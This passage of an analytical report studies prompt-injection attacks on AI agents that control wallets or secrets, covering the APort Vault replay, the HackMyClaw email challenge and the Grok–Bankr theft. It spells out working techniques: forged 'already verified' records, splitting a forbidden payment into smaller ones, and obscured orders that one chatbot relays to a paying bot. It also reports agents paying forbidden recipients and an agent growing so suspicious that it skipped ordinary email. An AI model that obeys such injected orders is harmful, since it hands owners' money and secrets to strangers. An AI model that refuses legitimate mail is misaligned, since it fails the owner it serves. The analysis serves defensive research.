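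The 140 failures without the layer are more informative, because they show how often it was needed. They came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. At Level 2, 111 of the 113 failures with full message sequences involved the same kind of attack, a forged record suggesting that the recipient had already passed a check. This kind of attack worked on seven of the 14 models. Five models never paid a forbidden recipient, and no individual attack at Levels 2 to 4 succeeded against more than five models. Attacks therefore transferred poorly between models, and an owner who switched models would probably escape a known attack but gain little protection from new ones.

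A determined attacker could probably succeed more than 0.18% of the time, since the replay sent old messages to models that the players had mostly never encountered, and nobody could revise an attack after a refusal. At Level 1, the live agent requested a transfer in about three-quarters of attempts, but the models in the replay did so in only 10.9% of runs. Uchibeke identifies the live model only as a version of Claude, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from stronger models and how much from the attacks being fixed in advance.

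Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the replay and discloses the conflict of interest. This is less of a worry because most of the data are public and the outcomes come from the record of executed transfers rather than anyone's opinion of a conversation. Uchibeke also had two AI judges read the transcripts, and one missed 36% of the failures that the record confirmed.

The layer still allowed payments to approved recipients in 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4, all in response to messages from people trying to beat the bank. Most of these runs were at Level 4, where the agent had instructions to make such payments, and Uchibeke did not try to judge which ones were legitimate. In a real business, paying a genuine supplier because an attacker asked can still cost money, and a list of approved recipients would not prevent it.

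The rules can also have gaps. In two weeks of testing before the launch, APort's team broke three of its eight core rules. The worst gap was that the layer judged each action separately, so a forbidden action passed when the testers split it into ten smaller ones. Uchibeke wrote during the contest that the team had fixed what it found, but *Before the Tool Call* still lists sequences of individually permitted payments as a limitation.

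## HackMyClaw: 6,000 emails and no leak

Fernando Irarrázaval launched the HackMyClaw challenge in February 2026. Its agent could send email and read secrets.env, a file of passwords and keys, and only written instructions told it not to pass the file on. It had no policy layer like the one at the top level of the APort Vault, which would have blocked the payment whatever the model decided. More than 2,000 people tried to make the agent leak the file, and nobody succeeded.

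The agent, Fiu, was a personal assistant that used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. It ran on OpenClaw, software that can give a language model access to email, files and the web. HackMyClaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), the challenge's web page, allowed attacks only by email and prohibited attacks on the server. Players could write in any language, try more than once and use AI to draft their messages, but anyone who sent automated mail in bulk risked a ban. The attacks were indirect injections because they were in mail that the agent read for its owner.

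The first person to send Irarrázaval the file's contents would win a prize. It started at $100 and reached $1,000 on 26 February, with $100 from Irarrázaval, $200 from an anonymous donor, and $200 and $500 from the sponsors Corgea and Abnormal AI, respectively. The agent held none of this money, so there is no on-chain record. The public log also omits the text of the emails, which leaves Irarrázaval's own account as the main evidence for the result. The result is probably correct, since a successful attacker had to come forward to collect the prize.

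Irarrázaval reported that the agent had received 400 emails about two hours after the challenge appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (20 February 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Irarrázaval's June post, which has the same title as Willison's commentary on it, gives the final count of more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people. So about two-thirds of the emails arrived before the prize reached $1,000.

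The instructions ran to about fifteen lines. One block told the agent never to reveal, quote or paraphrase the secrets file, and supplied a sentence to use if anyone asked. The second listed four things it must never do because of an email: reveal the secrets file or any credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data to outside addresses. Both blocks named the file that the attackers were trying to get. The June post and Willison both print only the second block, which makes the instructions look shorter than they were.

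### How low the success rate could be

With no successes in 6,000 emails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per email. That is low, but sending many emails costs little. If the true rate were 0.05%, an attacker who sent 1,000 independent emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success. In hentrep's *HackMyClaw* (2026), the Hacker News thread about the challenge, a commenter called InsideOutSanta made a similar point by comparing injection to spam, some of which gets through nearly perfect modern filters because there is so much of it.

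The bound assumes that the emails were independent and that each had the same chance of success. Repeat senders don't weaken it much. The average sender wrote only three emails, so a correlation of 0.1 between emails from the same person would raise the bound to 0.06%. (The average hides some persistent players, including one who sent 20 variations in four minutes.) A more serious problem is that all the emails went to one agent, whose behaviour changed as they came in. The bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

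| What counts as one trial | Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Each sender | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Each email before the agent noted an apparent exercise | About 500 | 0.6% |
| Each hourly mail check in the first three days | At most 72 | At least 4% |

The first bound applies to a single email and the second to everything one person sent. The last two rows allow for the agent becoming more likely to treat emails as attacks, and for it reading many emails at once.

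### Crude attacks beside subtle ones

The agent checked its mail every hour at first, and later every three hours to save money. If each hourly check produced one batch, the first 4,000 emails arrived in at most 72 batches, averaging at least 55 emails each. A correlation of 0.1 between emails in the same batch would cut the effective sample from 4,000 to about 620 and raise the bound to 0.5%. If all the emails in a batch succeeded or failed together, there would be only 72 trials, which gives the 4% bound in the table.

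But batch reading probably also lowered the attacks' chance of success, and correcting the sample size can't fix that. On the first day of the challenge, a commenter called jimrandomh predicted that the defender would win because, in a batch, "the weak attempts make the subtle attempts more obvious," not because the model was especially resistant. A carefully disguised request for the secrets file is much easier to recognise among twenty clumsy requests for the same file. In an ordinary inbox, the neighbouring emails would be invoices and newsletters, which wouldn't put the agent on alert.

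Irarrázaval replied within half an hour, agreed that this affected the exercise and suggested that using a new assistant for each email would be a better but more expensive test. The June post reports that when a batch opened with obvious injections, the agent became more suspicious of everything after them, which "contaminated the experiment". Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that the agent read each email in a fresh context, without seeing the others.

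The post doesn't give the date of that change or the number of emails it covered, but the change probably came after 20 February. By that date Irarrázaval had spent $200 on 4,000 emails, or 5 cents each. By June the bill was more than $500, so the later emails cost about 15 cents each if they account for the whole increase. Reading emails one at a time should cost more, and the February post doesn't mention the change. If it did come after 20 February, the agent read at most about 2,000 emails separately. The upper bound for those alone is 0.15%, which is still low and is more useful for somebody with a normal inbox.

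Batching may also have helped attackers. Another commenter, mpeg, claimed to have won an earlier contest against older models by making the model treat other players' text as part of a separate conversation, an attack that needs a shared context. A player called scottmf tried something similar on Fiu, with no known success, and complained that the outcome might depend on an email's position in the list. On balance, batching probably favoured the agent, since Irarrázaval saw its effect directly, but nobody has measured by how much.

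### An agent that expected attacks

HackMyClaw's agent came to suspect a test early on, although the challenge's web page said it had "no idea he's the target". Around the 500th email, the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". Some players had also emailed to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News. More than nine-tenths of the emails arrived after the agent had recorded its suspicion, and OpenClaw assistants can carry such notes from one session to the next.

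On the first day, a commenter, comex, warned that an agent that remembered earlier emails would become paranoid. A few hours later, another commenter, tylervigen, pointed out that nearly all incoming mail now appeared in the public log as an attack. Messages that would earlier have counted as a friendly hello were listed as "unknown" or "social engineering". According to the February post, after a few hundred attacks the agent began to skip emails because they looked like more injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

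A skipped email should count as a successful defence if the agent would also have skipped it in a normal week. If the agent skipped it only because hundreds of attacks had come before, the failed attack reveals little about what would happen if somebody else's assistant received the same email. Irarrázaval doesn't report how many emails the agent skipped. The restarts may have made it read more carefully again, but it is unclear whether they erased the note in its memory or whether that note carried over into the later, fresh contexts. Another commenter, veganmosfet, recommended resetting the agent's files as well as its context after each email, which would have removed this uncertainty.

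Everything the agent is known to have written suggests that it became more guarded. When one person sent it a screenshot of the Hacker News ranking, it answered that congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. A model that suspects a test could in principle become less guarded, since it might see less harm in giving away a secret it thinks is a dummy, but nothing in Irarrázaval's account points to this.

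That reply is funny, but an assistant that treats every friendly email as a trick isn't much use to its owner. Irarrázaval suggested in the thread that if the defender won, the lesson might be to tell agents to assume they are under attack. The commenter lufenialif2 asked how such an agent would handle real customer queries, and whether an outsider could disable it by announcing that an attack was under way. Another, RIMR, wanted proof that the agent could still do useful work, since anyone can write a prompt that makes a bot refuse everything. *Tensor Trust* dealt with this by accepting only defences that still let the account's owner in. HackMyClaw had no equivalent check, so a very cautious agent would have scored the same as one that could tell attacks from ordinary email.

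### Attacking without replies

Players also got almost no feedback. The agent could send email, but its instructions told it not to without Irarrázaval's approval, because answering everybody would have cost too much. A failed attack simply appeared in the log. The one known exception came on the first day, when Irarrázaval told the agent to send a snarky reply to the last 50 attackers. A player called arm32 received one and thought it might be a breakthrough.

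The agent's silence ruled out most adaptive attacks, since players could not tell a near miss from an email that the agent had skipped. It also meant that, to win, an email normally had to make the agent break both the rule against revealing the file and the rule against sending mail unprompted. Suppose one email in 500 could overcome the first rule, and one in 20 of those could also overcome the second. Only one email in 10,000 would then succeed, and the chance of seeing no leak in 6,000 would be about 55%. The absence of leaks is therefore compatible with a model that breaks the rule against revealing the file fairly often, provided that it seldom writes back.

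Irarrázaval could see the model's reasoning and would presumably have noticed many failures of this kind. The February post says that subtler attacks, such as fake support tickets and impersonations of authority, "got closer" than the crude ones, but it doesn't explain what "closer" meant. Opening the file or drafting a reply would be much more worrying than taking longer to refuse.

The commenter kevincloudsec concluded that the first 400 failures revealed "more about the attack surface than the model", because email is a narrow channel when the attacker can't build on responses. Irarrázaval told a different commenter that this part of the test was realistic, because most OpenClaw assistants will need human approval before they reply. That is a fair defence, but the result of zero leaks applies to assistants with the same restriction, and an owner who lets an agent answer strangers by itself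 can't rely on it.

A determined attacker could also have got around the silence. By 20 February Irarrázaval had published the agent's configuration, so anyone could have set up a copy with the same model, tested attacks on it in private and emailed only the best one to Fiu. Thieves could prepare for a real target in the same way. But building a copy takes time and running Opus 4.6 costs money, so probably few people bothered for a prize of a few hundred dollars. Irarrázaval describes the attacks seen by 20 February as mostly one-shot attempts.

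Gmail may also have blocked some attacks. One commenter wondered whether its spam filter was catching most of them before the agent saw them. Google also suspended the agent's account over the volume of traffic and took three days to restore it. Irarrázaval doesn't say whether the totals include emails the filter caught, or what happened to mail sent during the suspension. Any attacks that never reached the model should be excluded from the 6,000 when judging the model, but they can be counted when judging the whole system.

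### Model, instructions or set-up

Irarrázaval gives most of the credit to the model and its instructions. The February post concludes that clear instructions and a capable model "stopped basic attacks", but leaves open what sophisticated attackers with time and motivation could do. In June, Irarrázaval calls some of the attacks surprisingly sophisticated, admits to having expected injection to be much easier, and is "considerably more optimistic" as a result, but would still not trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. The post cites Anthropic's training against injection, along with a chart of the company's own test results, as a reason to expect smaller models to do worse.

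There is some direct evidence that the instructions mattered, because Irarrázaval saw the model refer back to them in its reasoning. But it might have refused without them, and nobody ran the agent without the fifteen lines to check. There is even less evidence that the model's training mattered, because no other model was tested. Willison takes the result as one more sign that such training is working. HackMyClaw is consistent with that view but adds little independent support for it, since batching, silence and the agent's suspicion could also largely explain why nothing leaked.

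Willison's other point, that 6,000 failures don't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail, is harder to dispute. The rule of three covers only further emails from the same crowd under the same conditions, and an expert with a new technique isn't a random draw from that crowd. In the thread, veganmosfet claimed to have already injected an OpenClaw agent that ran Opus 4.6 and was connected to Gmail by a different method, and blamed the software for passing emails to the model as if they were user messages. The comment includes no log, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, though, the same model and much the same software failed when connected to Gmail differently, and testing a single live set-up can't reveal that kind of variation.

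TZubiri thought the contest gave the defender every advantage and simulated nothing useful. Other sceptics in the thread objected mainly to its scope. One noted that it tested a single route to a single target, with a prompt written for that scenario. Another, cjonas, was more worried about agents that can also run code or open documents, where an attack may arrive through a less guarded route than the inbox. ryanrasti argued that stopping an agent from forwarding its owner's entire inbox is harder than hiding a secrets file. The fifteen lines did forbid sending data outside, so Fiu might have resisted that attack as well, but the contest offered no prize for it.

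TZubiri's verdict seems too harsh. The result makes it hard to maintain that Opus 4.6, with email access and no technical safeguards, would give up a secret to the first few hundred strangers who asked cleverly. That was a reasonable view before the challenge. Irarrázaval thought something like this, and presumably many of the people who sent an email did too. The result is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker who writes to an unsuspecting agent and gets answers.

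### What a second round could test

Irarrázaval proposed several changes, most of which would require more money to run the model. The first is to have the agent reply to every email. Players could then revise their attacks, and the second obstacle would disappear because the agent would already be writing to strangers. If the agent still never leaked, the lack of replies would explain little of the original result. If it leaked a few times, the transcripts would show whether players had needed the feedback or could have succeeded with a first email.

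Replies would also allow longer exchanges. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker who trades 20 emails with the agent is more dangerous than someone who sends 20 separate attempts, because each answer reveals something about the agent's limits and gives the attacker a chance to build rapport. To test this, the agent would need to remember its earlier emails with the same person so that rapport could build, but it must not see anyone else's, or the contamination would return. Each conversation would then naturally count as one trial. If 2,000 people each had one conversation and nobody succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.15% per conversation. At the original average of about 8 cents per email, 40,000 incoming emails (20 per conversation) would cost at least $3,300, and probably much more because the model would have to process the growing thread again for each reply.

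The other proposal is to test weaker models to find the point at which resistance fails, which would supply the control that Kaur recommends. In the thread, InsideOutSanta described an informal example, an OpenClaw agent on a different model, Kimi K2.5, that had orders to keep secrets and take commands only from its owner. Friends who messaged it over WhatsApp found it easy to manipulate, and it sometimes volunteered secrets because it confused one person with another. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those friends could chat with the agent and Fiu's attackers could not.

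A cleaner and cheaper comparison would reuse the emails Irarrázaval already has. If a weaker model with the same instructions and the same ban on replies leaked the file in response to 30 of them, the attacks would have been good enough to beat at least one model, and Opus 4.6's zero leaks would be evidence of a difference between the models. If the weaker model also leaked nothing, the set-up or the quality of the attacks would be a likelier explanation for Opus 4.6's result. Running Opus 4.6 on the same emails without the fifteen lines would test Irarrázaval's claim about simple instructions. Mixing each attack into a batch of ordinary mail, with a few genuine requests that the agent should handle, would answer both jimrandomh's objection and RIMR's.

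## The Grok and Bankr wallet theft of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, someone took three billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, in an attack that went through two AI systems built by different companies. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is a trading agent that takes orders in ordinary language, including from public posts on X that mention its account, Bankrbot. Nobody set limits for the attacker, whereas HackMyClaw's players could attack only one agent and had only one permitted way to reach it.

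### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Privy, which supplies the wallets, ties each one to the X account at first contact, so whoever controls the account controls the money. This is reasonable for a person's account, but Grok's account consists mostly of replies that strangers requested.

Grok's wallet became valuable in March 2025, after an X user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr issued the token. A share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet, which received more than half a million dollars within a week, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). At the time, an account needed five million of Bankr's own tokens to issue a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from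 Bankr's community sent it more. Outsiders could therefore already expand what the wallet was able to do by sending it tokens.

The first loss came on the day DRB launched. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of the fees. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, then made Bankrbot ignore Grok and told The Block that Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

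### What happened on 4 May

The transfer of three billion DRB from Grok's wallet to an outside address is well established. Bankr has confirmed that its software carried it out. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier and block number, so anyone can look it up on Base, the network that Freysa also used.

The steps that led to it are less certain. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs them from posts on X. Someone sent Grok a public message containing an obscured payment instruction. Grok restated the instruction in plain words in its reply and tagged Bankrbot, which treated the reply as an order from the wallet's holder.

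Most accounts say the message was in Morse code, but John mentions Morse code only as one of several methods known from similar attacks. The message's author deleted it, CryptoSlate could not review it, and John says nobody recovered the text, so nobody can repeat the exact attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker allegedly asked for the message to be translated and relayed to Bankrbot, while other accounts mention only the translation. Grok later described the theft on X as a prompt injection, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can repeat what others have written about an event.

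Accounts also disagree about whether the attacker put a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet. Bankr sells memberships as NFTs, unique tokens whose ownership the blockchain records, and the wallet held one at the time of the theft. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker gave it to the wallet to unlock Bankr's full transfer functions. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it there. The token's arrival should be on the blockchain too, so this would be easy to settle.

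The membership's role is less clear. Rivera Campos (2026) says in *How Grok got prompt-injected* that it let the wallet bypass the standard transfer limits. But Grok's wallet had already paid a stranger in March 2025, when, by Peaster's account, Bankr was still preparing to launch the membership scheme, so transfers didn't require a membership then. Bankr may have added that requirement later, or the attacker may have bought or noticed a token that made no difference.

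Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. They appear to be the number of tokens multiplied by a quoted price, which moves a lot for a small token like DRB. The attacker probably received less, because selling three billion tokens at once pushes the price down. According to a Cryptopolitan report reposted by MEXC, DRB crashed after the sale and then recovered.

### The disputed return

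0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. Some reports described the part the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty, a payment for reporting a security flaw. But according to BeInCrypto, the DRB Task Force, a group from that community, called the case outright theft and said that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

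The Cryptopolitan report instead says that Grok's wallet got all the funds back, in ether and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Both accounts could be true if the attacker sold the tokens for 20% less than their quoted value and returned all the proceeds. But Bankr's plan to discuss the remaining 20% suggests that somebody still had it.

The terms affect what kind of evidence the theft is. A fifth of the quoted value would be $30,000 to $40,000, somewhat less than Freysa's winner received. If attackers can expect to keep that much as a bounty, theft pays about as well as a good live-money challenge and might attract similar people. If the Task Force is right, the attacker wanted all the money but gave most of it up under pressure, and such pressure would deter anyone who cannot stay anonymous.

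### An order from the wrong author

Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order, but it wrongly treated a post from Grok's account as an instruction from whoever was entitled to spend Grok's money. A bank would make the same mistake if it accepted any payment order on a firm's headed paper, and the firm's receptionist used that paper to type up whatever visitors dictated. Any visitor could then withdraw money, even though the receptionist had no access to the firm's account and the bank checked the letterhead.

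Because the message is gone, it is impossible to say how badly Grok failed, or whether it failed at all. If the request was only for a translation, Grok performed an ordinary task that xAI offers the public, and Rivera Campos says it translated the message faithfully. A request to pass an order to a wallet bot would be more suspicious, and a more careful chatbot might have refused it. The episode does show that a stranger could get Grok to publish a sentence the stranger chose, but this is only dangerous when another system acts on the sentence.

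We can learn even less about Bankr's model. None of the accounts names it, and it is unclear whether it received the whole exchange or only Grok's reply. If it received only the reply, it had an ordinary request to send tokens, apparently from their owner, and a better model would have carried it out just as reliably. If it also received the stranger's message, it could have noticed that the order came from someone else, and missing that would count as a failure to resist indirect injection.

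The software around the models is easier to judge, because Bankr had already found and fixed this weakness. 0xDeployer said an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded block on Grok's replies, meant to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. Bankr left the block out when it rewrote the agent. An automated test could have caught this before release by sending the new version a payment order from Grok's account and checking whether a transaction followed. Such a test doesn't have to judge whether a message is an attack.

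The wallet's history is a rough test of that block. On the first day, without the block, Grok gave away about 4 ether. No further losses were reported while Bankrbot ignored Grok, but after the block was gone, someone took three billion DRB. Both models probably changed during those 14 months, and people may have stopped trying once Bankrbot stopped responding. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if the models were vulnerable only when the block was missing.

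### Why a test of either model would probably miss it

A benchmark that tested Grok alone could have asked it to translate a disguised payment order. Grok would have translated it correctly, and no money could have moved because the test gave it no wallet. A benchmark for Bankr's model would have included requests from a wallet's owner to send tokens, and would have scored a completed transfer as a success.

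The risk appears only when someone connects Grok to Bankrbot. If Grok restated a disguised order one time in five, and Bankrbot carried out 95% of the orders that came from a wallet's own account, a stranger would get paid in 19% of attempts. Making Bankrbot more reliable at carrying out those orders would raise that figure slightly.

AgentDojo comes closer, because it tests indirect injection. But its designers decide in advance whose instructions count as the user's. Bankr's software treated Grok as the user, so a tester who did the same would have classified the order that led to the theft as legitimate. To find the problem, the tester would have had to ask who can influence what Grok writes, which depends more on X and xAI than on Bankr's model.

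Some newer benchmarks test several agents together. *HARP* (2026) measures how harm grows as it passes through a group of agents, and one of its test systems handles bank transfers. In that system, a supervising agent must consult other agents in a set order before the customer-service agent may move money. Such a test could reveal that one agent trusts another's output too readily. However, the supervisor and the agents under it belong to a single system with shared instructions. xAI and Bankr had no such common design, and their products became linked because Bankr gives a wallet to any X account that contacts it.

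### Controls outside the model

After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also drew attention to several optional controls, including a switch that stops an account's X replies from triggering actions. BeInCrypto describes the optional controls as new, while CryptoSlate says that account owners already had them. CryptoSlate is right about at least one, because Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, as it stood in April, already described read-only API keys. (An API key is a password that lets other software use a service, and a read-only key cannot make payments.)

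By the middle of May, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* described a larger change: limits that apply to the whole wallet, with defaults of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Bankr checks them just before it sends a transaction to the blockchain, whether the order came from chat, X or other software. The documentation doesn't mention the theft, so the connection is an inference from the timing.

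| Control | Status after the theft | Effect on a transfer like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Block on orders from Grok's account | Reinstated | Stops it |
| $500 limit per transaction | On by default | Stops it |
| $500 limit per 24 hours | On by default | Stops it |
| List of permitted recipients | Off by default | Stops it if someone has turned it on |
| Switch to ignore orders in X replies | Optional | Stops it if someone has turned it on |
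| Pause on all transactions | Off by default | Stops it if someone has already paused the wallet |
| Read-only API keys and limits on where a key works | Optional | Probably none, because the order came through X |

The spending limits are the most useful of these for a wallet like Grok's. The theft was at least 300 times the limit for one transaction, and an attacker who took $500 a day would need 300 days to reach $150,000, so someone would probably notice before then. Bankr also rejects a transaction if it cannot find a price for the token, so an attacker can't get around the limit by choosing an obscure one. Changing the limits requires logging in to Bankr's website, so an attacker can't raise them by persuading a chatbot that only writes posts.

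The optional controls work only if someone turns them on. Bankr said that it held no keys to the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it, while BeInCrypto reports that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. If so, nobody was likely to log in and list permitted recipients. Requiring confirmation for large payments would not have helped either if Grok could confirm them with another public reply. It is unclear whether the new default limits cover wallets that Bankr created earlier, such as Grok's.

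The block on Grok's account stops every order that Grok posts, but it applies only to that account. Another company's chatbot could acquire a wallet in the same way, and Bankr would have to recognise it as a chatbot and block it too. A spending limit works without anyone keeping a list of chatbots to block.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, consider how insurance would have handled the case. An agent's provider deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules, such as a cap on payments. If the agent's records show a breach, the user receives compensation from the deposit. A payment rule would apply to the recipient and the amount "regardless of how the agent was persuaded", so nobody would need the deleted message. The insurance would not have stopped the transfer, and someone would have had to decide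 beforehand whom Grok's wallet was allowed to pay.

The scheme also needs records that a program can read. In tests on three benchmarks, it found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions as structured data. Many agents leave this information in conversation text. Bankrbot's authority to send the DRB, for example, came from a sentence in a public reply.

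### A success without a count of failures

Organisers would probably not have designed a live-money challenge around this route. HackMyClaw and the APort Vault both ruled out some kinds of attack. A challenge for Grok would probably have offered a prize for extracting a secret, and one for Bankrbot would probably have had players write to it directly. The thief could use both products together, and could perhaps also change the wallet's privileges beforehand by sending it a gift. The route was not entirely new, since Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok, but Bankr's developers had evidently stopped checking for it.

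Nobody had set the difficulty of the attack either, as a game's organisers can. The money in Grok's wallet had accumulated by accident, and it was protected by whatever safeguards Bankr had in place that week. The attacker could also keep the plan secret, choose when to attack and take tokens worth three or four times Freysa's prize.

But the attack's success rate can't be calculated, because the number of attempts is unknown. One success would be a rate of 10% if ten people had tried to get money out of the wallet since the rewrite, and 0.01% if 10,000 had. Both are plausible, because Grok's wallet was publicly labelled and well known among cryptocurrency traders, but many of them may not have tried because they believed Bankrbot still ignored Grok. It is also unknown how long the wallet was exposed, because 0xDeployer didn't say when the rewrite took place.

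The missing number can't be found on the blockchain, because an order that Bankrbot refuses produces no transaction. Some failed attempts may survive as public posts on X, but a search would find only posts that haven't been deleted, which excludes the one behind the only known success in 2026.

Published lists of incidents can miss successes too. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry, counts the 2026 theft as an incident that caused harm. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) lists the events of March 2025 only as a hazard, on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred. It doesn't mention the 4 ether that had already left the same wallet, so the two entries together record only one of the two losses.

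Bankr and xAI are better placed to count the attempts. Bankr's records should show how many posts from Grok's account asked for a payment and what happened to each, and xAI's should show how often people asked Grok to write such a post and it declined. Neither company appears to have published these numbers. A fair estimate would also have to exclude attempts made during the months when Bankrbot ignored Grok, because, like those at the top level of the APort Vault, they could not have succeeded whatever the models did.

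## Other losses from agents' wallets, and funded agents in ordinary use

Prompt injection probably explains the theft from Grok's wallet. Other agents have lost similar sums for quite different reasons, but published lists of "AI agent hacks" tend to group all these cases together.

### AIXBT: orders from a stolen control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025, a wallet it used for model portfolios sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into its dashboard, the control panel its team uses to run it. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes 0rxbt as saying the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the intruder allegedly used the dashboard to queue two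 fraudulent prompts that told the agent to pay.

If that is right, the prompts reached the agent the same way as its owners' real orders. A model much better at resisting strangers would probably have paid too, because nothing marked these orders as a stranger's. The failure was in the dashboard's security, so the case is almost no evidence about injection resistance.

The main evidence for a break-in is 0rxbt's word, and 0rxbt had a reason to prefer that explanation. AIXBT has its own token, which fell by more than 21% that day, and a stolen login is easier to fix than an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection. The team paused the dashboard and replaced its keys, which fits a break-in, though a careful team might have done the same after an injection. The Block noted that no detailed technical breakdown was available yet and suggested that the attacker may have manipulated the agent through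 social media posts. The dashboard's access logs could show whether someone broke in.

### Lobstar Wilde: a small request and a large mistake

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and an X account. Strangers created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and gave it, with a mocking comment, to people who begged for money.

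Within days, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the token, worth about $441,000 on paper. The recipient sold it within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The sale probably brought in so little because there were too few buyers for that many tokens.

Pash's post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traces the mistake to a crash. A tool name of more than 200 characters had stopped the agent's session from loading, so Pash started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent recovered its habit of giving tokens away from these, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase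 and sent it all.

Pash says this was not a prompt injection, and that seems right. The agent already had a habit of giving money to beggars, and Pash had told it to be itself and have fun, so the plea did not have to override any instruction. Persuasion explains only the $300 or so that the agent meant to send, less than 0.1% of what it sent, so the case is better evidence about memory and arithmetic than about resistance to persuasion. A policy layer with a $500 limit per transaction, like the one Bankr later introduced, would have stopped the mistake and still allowed the agent's usual gifts.

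Some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. The agent earned fees whenever people traded its token, and its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The blockchain can confirm the transfer and the sale, but the story about the forgotten balance comes from Pash. If the transfer was staged, it is even weaker evidence about how agents respond to attackers.

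### How a mixed list overstates injection

These cases are easy to miscount because of how they are labelled. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), another of the organisation's AI-generated entries, mentions the unauthorised dashboard access but also says that "malicious prompts" triggered the transfer. Anyone searching for losses caused by malicious prompts will find AIXBT and may well count it as a prompt injection.

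BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, attributes more than $45 million in losses linked to AI trading agents to "protocol-level weaknesses". It then names prompt injection as the most dangerous form of attack "in nearly every case", so a reader could easily conclude that injection caused all of these losses. The distinction matters because protocol weaknesses and model weaknesses need different fixes.

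Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* lists the Grok theft beside a loss of more than $40 million in January 2026, which it blames on "memory poisoning" of trading agents. Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an agent keeps. It can be a form of indirect injection, but a label is not enough to establish what happened in a particular case. The classification of that one entry matters more than everything else on the list:

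| Losses included | Total | Share due to injection |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde, at quoted prices | $697,000 | 22% |
| The same, with Lobstar Wilde's tokens at their sale price | $296,000 | 51% |
| First row plus $40 million, if injection did not cause it | $40.7 million | 0.4% |
| First row plus $40 million, if injection did cause it | $40.7 million | 99% |

These figures use the low estimate of $150,000 for the Grok theft, the only one of the three smaller losses they count as injection. Calling all three injections would overstate the number of cases threefold and their value nearly fivefold. The second row also shows how much the figures depend on the price of a thinly traded token. A total for "money lost to prompt injection" is close to meaningless until someone establishes what caused the largest loss.

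### A demonstration on Coinbase's AgentKit

x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (11 April 2026) described a weakness that could allow theft through AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for connecting agents to wallets. The researcher built an agent following Coinbase's quickstart pattern and sent it a message requesting a transfer. The agent made the payment with no built-in step for a person to confirm it. The researcher used a test network, where the currency has no value, so nothing was stolen.

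This evidence has an advantage over the thefts, because the cause is known and anyone with the same software could try to repeat it. But the test is narrower than the title suggests. The message came in the user's own turn, and the published code includes no owner instructions forbidding the payment, so the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, did roughly what a wallet assistant is meant to do.

That is still dangerous if a developer lets the public talk to an agent with the developer's wallet, because any stranger can then instruct the agent as its user. But the demonstration doesn't test indirect injection. x402warden also says the weakness extended to unlimited token approvals, which let another address spend an owner's tokens later, and to commands on remote computers. The transactions published as proof are small transfers.

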